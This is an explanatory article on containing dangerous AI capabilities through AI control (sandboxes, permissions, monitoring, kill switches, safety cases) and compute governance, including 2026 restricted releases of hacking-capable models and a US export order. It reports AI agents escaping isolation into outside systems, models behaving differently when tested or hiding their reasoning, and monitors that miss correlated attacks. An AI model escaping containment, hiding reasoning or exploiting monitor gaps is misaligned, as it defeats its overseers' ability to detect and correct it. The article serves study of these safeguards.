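# AI Control and Compute Governance as Ways to Contain Dangerous AI Capabilities

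## What containment means and where limits can be placed

In AI safety, containment means limiting the harm an AI system can do, even if it has unsafe goals or dangerous abilities. It takes two main forms. AI control restricts what a model can reach and do while it runs. Compute governance restricts who can obtain compute, the specialized chips and data centers used to build and run models. Developers apply AI control inside their own systems, while governments carry out most compute governance through export rules and requirements for companies.

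AI control and compute governance both respond to dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could cause mass harm if someone misused or misdirected them. Examples include help with biological weapons and advanced hacking. If a model finds and exploits software flaws better than most professionals, a bank can use it to repair its own systems, but a criminal can also use it to break into them.

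The usual answer to such a model is alignment, which means making it pursue the goals its developers and users intend. *AI Control*, an explainer from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, says that alignment tries to stop a model from attempting something harmful, while AI control tries to make the attempt fail. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise defines control as safeguards that prevent harm even from a misaligned model. The argument for using both is that developers often cannot tell whether training removed a dangerous tendency or only made it rarer, because a model's behavior comes from learned patterns that experts cannot fully read.

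Anthropic's May 2026 post *How we contain Claude across products* splits the risk of a deployment into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do. Better training and safeguards have lowered the likelihood. The possible damage, which Anthropic calls the blast radius, grows as models gain skill and access. By 2026 the company routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. Containment limits the possible damage. If containment can't limit the damage enough, a developer can withhold the model, as Anthropic did in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview because it judged the model's blast radius too high for release.

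### Three lines of defense

A developer worried about the hacking model can first try to build it without the ability to hack. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes two ways to do this. Developers can filter out training data that teaches the skill, or they can apply "unlearning", extra training that suppresses a skill the model already has. Filtering is expensive and error-prone at the scale of the internet, and it seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviors. Nobody has yet made unlearning robust. Both methods are hard to apply to hacking because a model needs largely the same knowledge to attack software as to write and repair it.

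The next option is to leave the ability in place and train the model to refuse harmful requests. Developers do this mainly with human feedback, rewarding answers that people rate well. Attackers keep finding prompts that get around the training. Bengio and colleagues cite one crowd-sourced effort that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Refusal also depends on recognizing harmful requests, which is hard when a defender testing a network may ask exactly what an intruder would.

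Containment assumes that the model can hack and will do so in this instance. The developer can run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which it cannot post to the internet or change outside files. The developer can also monitor it for suspicious activity or require a person to approve certain steps. However, a sandboxed model cannot do jobs that require acting on the outside world.

Many authors count only two lines of defense, the first being everything trained into the model and the second being external safeguards. Prevention and refusal are worth separating because they differ in how well they last once the developer no longer controls the model. Further training can remove refusals, whereas Bengio and colleagues report that filtering training data shows promise for making a model resistant to such tampering.

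Limits on hardware serve prevention as well as containment. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips working together, so an actor who cannot get them cannot create the hacking model. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, gives the example of US controls on chip sales to China, which aim to hamper the development of frontier models there. It also discusses more targeted ideas, such as chips that connect at high speed to only a few others, and a cryptographic "start switch" that several parties would have to turn together before a risky training run could begin.

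Once the model exists, a cap on chips limits how many copies can work at once and how fast, because every copy needs chips to run on. The same idea applies within a single company. CSET describes giving an AI agent (a model that takes actions rather than only answering) a fixed compute budget or a time limit enforced by the hardware.

### How to measure computing power

The basic unit of computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one arithmetic step on numbers with a fractional part, such as 2.5 × 1.3. A count of FLOP measures an amount of work, like a distance in kilometers, while FLOP per second measures speed. A chip that runs at one petaFLOP per second (10¹⁵ operations per second) does 86,400 petaFLOP of work in a day, according to *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a study of national competition over AI.

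Training creates a model by feeding it an enormous number of examples and adjusting its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it, to reduce its mistakes. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a figure that *Beyond Training* (2026) lists among current and former legal thresholds. A training run of that size would take the one-petaFLOP chip about 317 years, or ten thousand such chips about 12 days if they could all work at full speed.

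Inference means running the finished model. *Iris Content Guard* (2026), a paper on automated review of conversations, uses the common approximation that inference takes two operations per active parameter for each token. Active parameters are the weights used in the calculation, and a token is a word or piece of a word. A model with 100 billion active parameters therefore needs about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to process 1,000 tokens, which would take the same chip a fifth of a second. At that rate, the ten thousand chips that trained a model in 12 days could then process about 50,000 exchanges of 1,000 tokens every second. Anyone with enough hardware to train a dangerous model can also run it on a huge scale as soon as training ends.

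US export controls rate chips by a third measure, total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 8,000. If it runs at half that speed on 16-bit numbers, its TPP is still 8,000, so a manufacturer cannot change the rating just by quoting speed at a different precision. TPP measures a chip's capacity rather than the computation used in a training run, which is measured in total FLOP.

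### From chip to action

Developing an AI model that can hack starts with physical goods. A chip manufacturer can decline to sell to a buyer, a government can require a license, and a data center operator can check who is renting.

The next place to set limits is the training run. According to Bengio and colleagues, its main stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. A law can set requirements for runs above a compute threshold, and the developer can filter the data or pause to test the model for dangerous capabilities. Cloud providers can learn something about this stage from network traffic, without reading anyone's files. Heim and colleagues point out that a cluster serving customers needs constant internet traffic, while a cluster used for training typically uses locally stored data.

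Training produces a set of weights, stored as files, and a person with the files and suitable hardware can run the model. Ordinary security measures, such as restricting who can read the files, can limit access. CSET also describes a less obvious limit, a cap on the total data that may leave a data center, which makes the weights of leading models harder to move out because they are so large. If the developer publishes the weights, producing an open-weight model, it has no practical way to get them back. The forum post *Beyond the Threshold* observes that the compute used in training then has no bearing on how far the model spreads. A competitor can also copy part of a model's ability without access to the weights by training another model on its outputs, a technique known as distillation.

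A developer that keeps a model's weights to itself sees every request made at inference. It can screen inputs and outputs, give customers different permissions, and close accounts. None of these checks apply when a user downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately.

The last step is action, where permissions can limit what a model does. A model that only produces text needs a person to carry out an attack, but an agent with a browser and access to a company's servers could carry it out directly. CSET gives the example of an agent that may propose changes to a company's code but may not make them permanent without human review. Developers can also keep passwords and access keys out of the sandbox. Willison's software blog (2026) quotes Anthropic's reasoning that a credential that never enters the sandbox cannot leak from it, whether the cause is a user, the model or an outside attacker.

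### Four problems that need different limits

Few limits depend as little on the cause of the harm as that one. The hacking model can do harm in four ways, and most limits prevent only some of them.

| Problem | With the hacking model | Where a limit can still act |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by customers | A subscriber uses it to attack a hospital | Inference and actions: customer checks, filters, closed accounts |
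| Theft or copying | A spy steals the weights, or a rival distills the model | Stored weights and outputs beforehand; access to chips afterwards |
| A rival state building its own model | A government trains an equivalent from scratch | Chips and the training run |
| A model acting against its developer | An agent turns its skill on the company's own servers | Inference and actions: sandboxes, permissions, monitoring |

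Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that misuse, misalignment, organizational failure and competition can have different causes and need different safeguards. A system can be misused even when it works exactly as its makers intended. Aligning it better with the user's wishes does not stop a user who wants to attack a hospital.

Theft makes the first problem worse because a thief with the weights can discard the developer's filters, ignore its account rules and train away the refusals. Hardware is then almost the only remaining constraint. A rival state that trains its own model is not bound by those safeguards either. AI control at the original developer is close to irrelevant in both cases, which is the main reason to consider compute governance alongside it. Export controls, in turn, do nothing about an agent that misbehaves inside the company that lawfully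 owns the chips.

That fourth problem can end in loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is very costly or impossible. The problem was no longer hypothetical by late 2026. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, notes that AI agents broke out of evaluations that summer and reached real systems, after which the labs quickly tightened restrictions. Verma worries that the ability to detect loss of control, which developers need for containment, has fallen behind what the models can do.

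### From confinement to capability control

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considered an early version of this problem, in which a customer runs someone else's program on confidential data. The customer can block the program's access to other files, but the program might still pass the data to its owner, usually without detection. Forbidding the program to call any other program would guarantee confinement, but Lampson judged this "quite impractical", since even routine requests to the operating system can leak information. The workable alternative was a trusted supervisor program that blocks every known channel, though Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify all the channels in even a moderately complex system. Where blocking was too burdensome, a customer could tolerate some leakage and limit its rate, which is much the same logic as Anthropic's cap on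 the blast radius.

Lampson was guarding against the program's owner, whereas the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* dealt with the danger from the program itself once it far exceeded human intelligence. Bostrom divided the responses into motivation selection, which shapes what an AI wants and corresponds roughly to alignment, and capability control, which limits what it can do. *Superintelligence 13*, part of an online reading guide to the book, lists the main methods of capability control. Boxing restricts the AI's contact with the outside world. Incentive methods arrange its surroundings so that it benefits from cooperating. Stunting limits its abilities or its information, and tripwires shut it down if it crosses a set boundary. Each method had an evident weakness. For example, a boxed AI must interact with the world to be of any use, and a strong AI might infer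 a great deal from very little information.

Bostrom therefore recommended capability control only as a supplement to alignment. *Superintelligence 20*, from the same guide, summarizes his position that capability control is a short-term measure and that people will at some point have to choose the AI's motivations. According to the summary published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, Bostrom held that either kind of method must be in place before an AI reaches superintelligence, because it might be impossible to constrain afterwards.

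The reading guide also raised the objection that an unconstrained AI built by someone less careful may outcompete a well-boxed one. Bostrom's methods act on one system at a time, so they can't restrain that second builder, but compute governance might. The later essay *Option control* allows for such measures because it treats an AI's options as the product of its capabilities and its environment, either of which people can restrict.

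The guide also acknowledged that a constrained AI might be nearly as useful as an unconstrained one, and researchers have since built a field on that possibility. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, coined the term "AI control" in December 2023 for the effort to get useful work out of models that may be trying to misbehave. It was a fringe interest at first. According to CSET, none of the research papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 were about control. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan called for a program to develop AI control systems.

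## AI control: limiting what an untrusted model can do

Developers have no reliable way to verify a model's goals. To a developer watching its behavior, a model that shares their aims would look the same as one that behaves well only when observed. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) lists evidence that some models change their behavior when they detect a test. OpenAI measures alignment with standard tests, monitoring and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behavior, and acknowledges in *How we measure alignment* (2026) that each method has shortcomings.

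AI control tries to make safety independent of a model's goals by limiting what the model can do. Developers can set these limits even if nobody can verify those goals. Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* argues that a lab's safety measures should prevent unacceptably bad outcomes even if its models are misaligned and deliberately try to subvert those measures. Similarly, a bank that requires two signatures on a large transfer doesn't need to know whether either clerk is honest.

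Control is attractive in practice because ability is easier to test than motive. *ControlConf 2026* (2026), an account of the field's second annual conference, describes control as turning safety into a question about capability, namely whether the model can defeat a given defense. Testers can tell a model to sabotage a company's code under realistic restrictions and count how often it succeeds, but they can't look inside it to see whether it has a motive to do so.

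### What a developer has to show

A developer who calls a model controlled has to name the outcomes it wants to prevent and show that the model could not cause them under its restrictions. Suppose a company uses a model skilled at hacking to repair the company's own software. The outcomes might include stolen weights or a hidden flaw in the repaired code. The company would need evidence that the model cannot reach the weights and that someone would notice the flaw before the code went live. It would also need to show that its tests were hard enough, because stopping a weak attempt at sabotage is little evidence that the company could stop a capable one.

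Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out an industry-wide version of this standard. It applies once people rely heavily on an AI system that has extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. The developer should then make "a strong argument" that the system will not carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

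Such an argument is called a safety case, a term from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* defines safety cases as comprehensive, structured arguments about risk that rest on evidence. OpenAI treats them as a goal, because each new level of AI capability adds complexity that makes the same rigor hard to achieve.

The argument is easiest to make for a weak model. Anthropic expects early versions of the argument to be fairly simple and to rely heavily on what the model cannot do, but this reasoning weakens as models improve. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had reached a separate threshold, for automating AI research, and that doing so depended on more subjective judgment than the company would like.

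Better models also make monitoring harder. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) presents Google DeepMind's plan for controlling the agents it uses internally. The company's monitors currently read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. If models learn to hide their reasoning, or to reason without visible text, developers will have to judge them by their actions and perhaps inspect their inner workings. Another problem is that models that do much of a lab's research also produce much of the evidence about their own safety. Anthropic's policy calls for developers in that position to consider whether AI systems have manipulated key evidence.

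### The parts of a control regime

DeepMind bases its plan on the precautions companies already take against rogue employees, but the comparison has limits. In Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026), Rohin Shah, who leads DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team, points to systematic differences between AI and people. The article adds that agents might act far faster and at greater scale than any single employee.

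Permissions determine which tools, data and accounts an agent can use. They do not depend on anyone spotting bad behavior, but the agent has to stop and ask when a job needs something unforeseen. DeepMind extends permissions step by step as it verifies an agent's behavior, which Shah and Flynn compare to a driving instructor who trusts the student but keeps a second set of brakes. This is slightly at odds with the argument for control, since a model that behaves well only under observation would gain permissions too. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, reduces interruptions with an "auto mode", in which a model, rather than the user, decides whether to allow each action. The permissions are then only as good as that model's judgment.

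Isolation cuts a model off from outside networks. OpenAI trains its models offline and automatically stops training if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Because an isolated model can't act on outside systems, isolation suits training and testing better than paid work. Isolation can also fail. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that in July 2026, agents the company meant to isolate broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

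Monitoring alerts someone to step in but doesn't restrict a model by itself. DeepMind uses trusted AI systems to review a working agent's reasoning, plans and actions. Such review takes extra computing power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. DeepMind judges its monitoring by coverage (the share of traffic it sees), recall (the share of misaligned behavior it catches) and time to response. A monitor that sees 90% of traffic and catches 80% of the misbehavior in it catches 72% of the total, and this helps only if someone responds before the damage is done.

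The required response time depends on the action. For low-risk steps that people can undo, Shah and Flynn accept a delayed review of the transcripts, which lets the agent keep working. For something like a major cyberattack, they want the monitor to block the action before it happens. Blocking reduces the agent's usefulness more than delayed review does, because the agent has to wait for the monitor's decision and each false alarm stops legitimate work.

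In human review, a person checks what a model proposes before it takes effect. This slows the work to the speed at which people can read, a serious drawback when a model writes code faster than anyone can check it. DeepMind's prototype therefore uses an AI monitor to review coding agents' work and escalate only what looks suspicious. After a million coding tasks, most of the events it had flagged came from agents that misread a request or were too eager to complete it, with no adversarial intent. This is encouraging about current agents, but reviewers who see mostly such mistakes may get little practice at recognizing deliberate sabotage.

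Developers can also limit autonomy, for example by capping how long an agent works before someone checks on it. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), persistence helps a model solve hard, open-ended problems but gives it more chances to do something unwanted. When OpenAI staff tried out a long-running model, they saw new kinds of failure that earlier tests had missed, and the company paused access. A strict time limit would have lowered the risk, but it would also have removed much of the reason for building that model.

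These measures are all more useful if the developer can stop the model quickly. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that OpenAI staff who receive an alarm must pause the activity unless they determine within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Once someone gives the order, research workloads stop producing output within 35 seconds, according to 日本時事新聞. The human decision is therefore much slower than the shutdown, and a fast agent can do a lot in half an hour. Pausing sooner would interrupt more legitimate work. A pause also requires that the developer still has control of the model, whereas emergency shutdown deals with systems that have already escaped control.

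### When layers fail together

No single restriction is reliable enough, so developers stack several, an approach known as defense in depth. Suppose the company with the hacking model checks the model's permissions, monitors its actions and has a person review its code. If each layer misses 10% of harmful attempts and the failures are independent, all three miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of attempts, so 10 out of 10,000 would succeed.

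If the layers share a weakness, so that any attempt that gets past one gets past all of them, the joint failure rate is 10%, and 1,000 of the 10,000 attempts succeed. The second and third layers then add expense without stopping any more attempts.

Even a small overlap in what the layers miss matters. If all three miss the same 1% of attempts and otherwise fail independently, with each still missing 10% overall, about 1.1% of attempts succeed, roughly eleven times the rate if all their failures were independent. Nearly all of these successes come from the shared 1%, so improving the layers elsewhere would barely help. Such overlaps can arise easily. For example, a reviewer who sees only what the monitor flags will miss everything the monitor misses.

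Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked how far this problem affects alignment. They considered seven techniques for making models safe and worked through which of seven conditions would defeat each one. The conditions included a sudden jump in capability and a model that pretends to be aligned from early in its training.

Dung and Mai found that the techniques that are easiest to adopt share almost all their weaknesses. These include training on human ratings, training on ratings from another AI, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. All of them fit the standard way of building models and assume that judging an answer is easier than producing it. Two approaches that are harder to adopt avoid most of those weaknesses. One would build an AI that explains and predicts but does not act, and the other would have people break every hard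 task into easier parts. Dung and Mai also considered a pair of methods that is moderately hard to adopt, in which two models debate in front of a judge while researchers adjust the internal patterns linked to traits such as honesty. They found this pair promising because each method makes up for most of the other's weaknesses.

The analysis is theoretical, and Dung and Mai describe it as exploratory. Their comparison leaves out monitoring and other control measures, which they consider promising additions because these work so differently from training. That is a good argument for adding control to alignment, but it does not show that the layers of a control regime fail independently of one another.

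Some evidence suggests that layers of monitoring may not fail independently. Axios reports that Anthropic's monitoring caught about half of the simulated attacks in one test. Over ten trials, it never detected 20 of the 40 attacks and detected only 8 every time. If each attack had an independent 50% chance of detection in each trial, fewer than one in a thousand would have escaped all ten. Repeating the same check evidently added little against half of the attacks. A developer who wants redundancy needs layers that check for different signs of an attack, and ideally a team that looks for attacks they all miss. The test also used a fixed set of attacks, while a capable model that meant harm might choose when to attack, so the average detection rate could understate the danger.

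### What companies and governments require

Anthropic's policy, in the version that took effect in July 2026, separates what the company will do from what it thinks every developer should do. The standard on sabotage is in the second group, as are the measures Anthropic eventually expects to take to meet it: dividing up internal access, reviewing code, monitoring, and gathering evidence that models cannot carry out irreversible sabotage and are not inclined to deceive, manipulate or sabotage users. The company itself promises to report on its models' capabilities, its monitoring and the overall risk every three to six months. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of an earlier version from 2026, interprets the commitment at this threshold similarly.

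Anthropic expects to keep meeting the industry standard but says it cannot guarantee this. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It does promise to delay in narrower circumstances, such as when it has a model able to automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. An outside review is mandatory only when a report covers a model that capable and the public version omits important information, though the trust that oversees the company can also ask for one.

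Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold for models that understand their situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out their significantly undermining human control. When a model reaches this threshold, Google periodically assesses the risk and adds safeguards, such as monitoring the chain of thought, if it judges the remaining risk unacceptable. An internal body must accept that risk before any external release or high-risk internal use. Once a model can greatly accelerate or fully automate AI research, the review must also include a safety case.

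Two features weaken this as a test of control. Google does not require the review for further development, and it may accept a model at the lower threshold because the model seems very unlikely to have harmful tendencies. Accepting a model for that reason depends on a judgment about its goals, which control was supposed to avoid.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before deployment for a model whose dangerous abilities reach the "High" level, and during development as well for one that reaches "Critical". *Updating our Preparedness Framework* adds that an internal advisory group reviews the safeguards and recommends to the company's leaders whether deployment is safe enough. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the critic ailabwatch welcomed the attention to misalignment inside the company but called the 2025 text inadequate on that risk. The critic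 argued that the text wasn't much of a commitment because it did not say how much assurance the safeguards had to provide.

OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the change to the Hugging Face incident and to preliminary evidence that the company's forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. In September, OpenAI called for all developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing a frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. By November, it had published a scheme in *Managing frontier AI risk* that uses sandboxes during research; alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use; and safeguards against misuse and misalignment after release. Restricting who may use the finished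 model is a separate decision.

Public rules are less specific about which restrictions to use. Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, developers write a safety and security framework and publish a summary. They must assess loss of control among other risks, but can largely choose their own safeguards. OpenAI published its summary as the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

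The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a scientific assessment and imposes no duties. It judged that current systems could not yet cause a loss of control but were improving in relevant abilities, according to *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, a literature review miclchen wrote with an AI model. That judgment predates the Hugging Face incident, which was serious but left OpenAI able to regain control.

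California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and report serious safety incidents to the state. Anthropic addresses such legal requirements in separate documents, so its voluntary policy does not fully describe its legal duties.

### Bought time or false assurance

Redwood Research's case for control applies to a limited period. It argues that labs can control the first models capable of transformative work without fundamental breakthroughs. Those models could then help with research, including on alignment, before anyone builds systems too capable to contain. Control also protects that research. One fear at ControlConf was that a model with superhuman coding skill might sabotage the alignment of its successor while still too weak to seize power directly.

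The opposing worry is that a developer will assume controls that work on current models will also work on future ones. Most current misbehavior does not come from scheming, so a monitor's success in catching it is weak evidence that the monitor would catch a model that plans around it. Aryan Bhatt argued at the conference that many current techniques would become obsolete, or need substantial changes, if labs could no longer read chains of thought. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) warns that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. Confidence in the controls can increase this danger by encouraging a developer to grant more access.

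Supporters can reply that people can at least measure and repair the failures of control measures. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. A company that relied on its model's training alone would have no such list of vulnerabilities to work from. This reply seems right, and such testing makes false assurance less likely when the developer publishes the results. But it doesn't show whether control will still work once a model can find weaknesses that the testers can't.

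Much then depends on what developers do when they cannot make the safety case. OpenAI paused access to its long-running model in July 2026. In August, it halted its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports. Both pauses followed failures, but control buys time only if a developer is also willing to stop when it has just a warning. One hypothesis at ControlConf was that labs have enough safety techniques but are unwilling to give up capability to use them. Dung and Mai call that sacrifice a "safety tax" and expect more developers to avoid it as it rises.

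## Restricting who may use a finished model

A developer can let selected users benefit from a dangerous model while withholding it from everyone else. This is possible only while the developer keeps the weights to itself. Advanced hacking has been the main test of this approach, because defenders also need the skill and the organizations that maintain the most important software are few enough for a developer to select individually.

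### A head start for defenders

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release and gave it to a small group of organizations for defensive use. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, would use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic had already used the model to find thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

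Anthropic expected other developers, some of them less careful, to reach the same level of skill before long. Restricting the model would therefore only gain time, but defenders could use that time to fix flaws before attackers could exploit them. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, found this reasoning convincing and called the restriction necessary.

A head start helps only if defenders can repair flaws about as fast as they find them. In a joint report cited by CyberScoop, three security organizations expected attackers with AI to overwhelm many defenders in the near term because patching is slow. A short list of approved users also leaves out most of the people who need protection. On June 2, Anthropic added 150 organizations to its list, including power, water and health care companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program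 to 150 more organizations* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organizations had by then spent two months lobbying the company for access. OpenAI was similarly vetting users of its own cybersecurity models, so two private companies had a large say in who could use the best tools to defend themselves.

### One model, two versions

On June 9, Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. A small number of Glasswing partners received Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, while the public received Fable 5, which had much stricter ones.

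Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, check the public version's requests and answers for potentially harmful hacking tasks. If a classifier detects one, it blocks Fable 5 from responding and the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. The user still gets help, so a false alarm is less disruptive than if the request were simply refused. But the arrangement is only as safe as Opus 4.8, because that model handles the blocked requests.

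A classifier has to draw a line between clearly harmless and clearly harmful requests. Anthropic drew it well within the harmless range, so that a trick that gets a request slightly past the line would usually unlock only something harmless. This safety margin means the classifiers also block many legitimate requests. Fortune (2026) reported that at least 95% of early sessions ran entirely on Fable 5. The share is probably much lower for security professionals, whose ordinary work looks most like an attack.

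Before the launch, Anthropic, the US and UK governments and outside testers spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), they found no method that broadly defeated the safeguards. The company expected people to find narrower methods, and it kept customers' data for 30 days to investigate them.

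### Eighteen days in June

The public version was available for three days. On the evening of June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times (2026), which cites a copy of the letter seen by Bloomberg. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone but kept its other models available.

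Lutnick's stated reason was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain or use the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The immediate cause was Amazon researchers' report of a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, called the weakness grave and said that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that runs export controls, later told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. He added that such letters do not need other departments' approval, S&P Global (2026) reports.

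Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and exposed nothing unique to its strongest models. In its tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. The company argued that if every developer had to withdraw products over such findings, nearly all new releases would stop. It did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe models, but it wanted the law to set out a process with clear standards, based on technical facts. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

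Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake, and it made the comparison with other models itself. A minor hole in a filter can also be a sign of larger ones, which would have been a fair reason for caution. But the letter addressed that worry poorly, because export law deals with transfers to foreigners. An order based on it barred a British hospital from using a model the government considered unsafe but, at least on paper, left American criminals free to use it.

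Access came back in stages. Wingrove and Metz's *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026) reports that Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again on June 26. The exemption also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic, but Fable 5 remained restricted. The same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at the government's request. Commerce lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Mythos 5 went first to a set of US organizations while Anthropic and the government discussed the remaining partners. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that the company widened defenders' access to the model through security firms in August.

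To settle the dispute, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also interrupts ordinary coding more often. If exactly 1% of attempts succeeded and each were independent, a user who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. This is why the company also watches accounts for repeated attempts. According to Anthropic, government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The center is part of the Commerce Department, which makes the original order harder to understand.

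Rasser (2026) concludes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States has no standard way to assess such risks and no remedy milder than a shutdown. Anthropic has since proposed that developers score each weakness in a model's safeguards by how much ability it unlocks, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. A shared scale like this would have given both sides something specific to argue about in June.

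### Checking who the user is

The June withdrawal applied to all users because Anthropic didn't know enough about them. It now asks users of its most capable security tools for more information. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access, introduced on October 6. Glasswing members moved to the highest level.

| Level | Work it allows | Who may apply | Users | Target for a decision |
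|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Investigating incidents, analyzing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organizations and individuals | No default limit for organizations | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorized attacks that test an organization's defenses | Organizations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | Up to 25 | None; the US government takes part in the review |

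Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations supply their registration details and, for the higher levels, evidence such as professional certifications or published research. Even these checks would not have satisfied the June order, because the program accepts a driver's license, which usually doesn't establish citizenship.

Verifying someone's identity doesn't reveal what they will do with the model. Anthropic therefore generally requires members to let it retain their data, bans some activities at every level, such as extortion and denial-of-service attacks, and can withdraw access. Verified accounts are also a target for theft, so organizations at the lowest level have had to replace their access keys at least every seven days, and from December 15 they may no longer use long-lived keys.

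Resale is another way around an identity check. A security firm with separate approval may use Claude on a client's behalf, but the client may receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. Anthropic does not yet approve products that would let a firm's customers prompt the less restricted model themselves.

### Is an answer an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which BIS privately notifies one company that a particular kind of transaction now needs a license. The requirement applies at once, with no public comment. Export controls normally work through published lists of goods and technologies, which companies can check. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Commerce had not previously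 applied one to all foreigners.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) by the law firm Mayer Brown. One is a statute that lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on military intelligence users in countries of concern, including China and Russia. The firm accepts that the models' reported hacking skills give the government a factual basis for concern about those users, but finds no precedent for basing a worldwide requirement on that concern.

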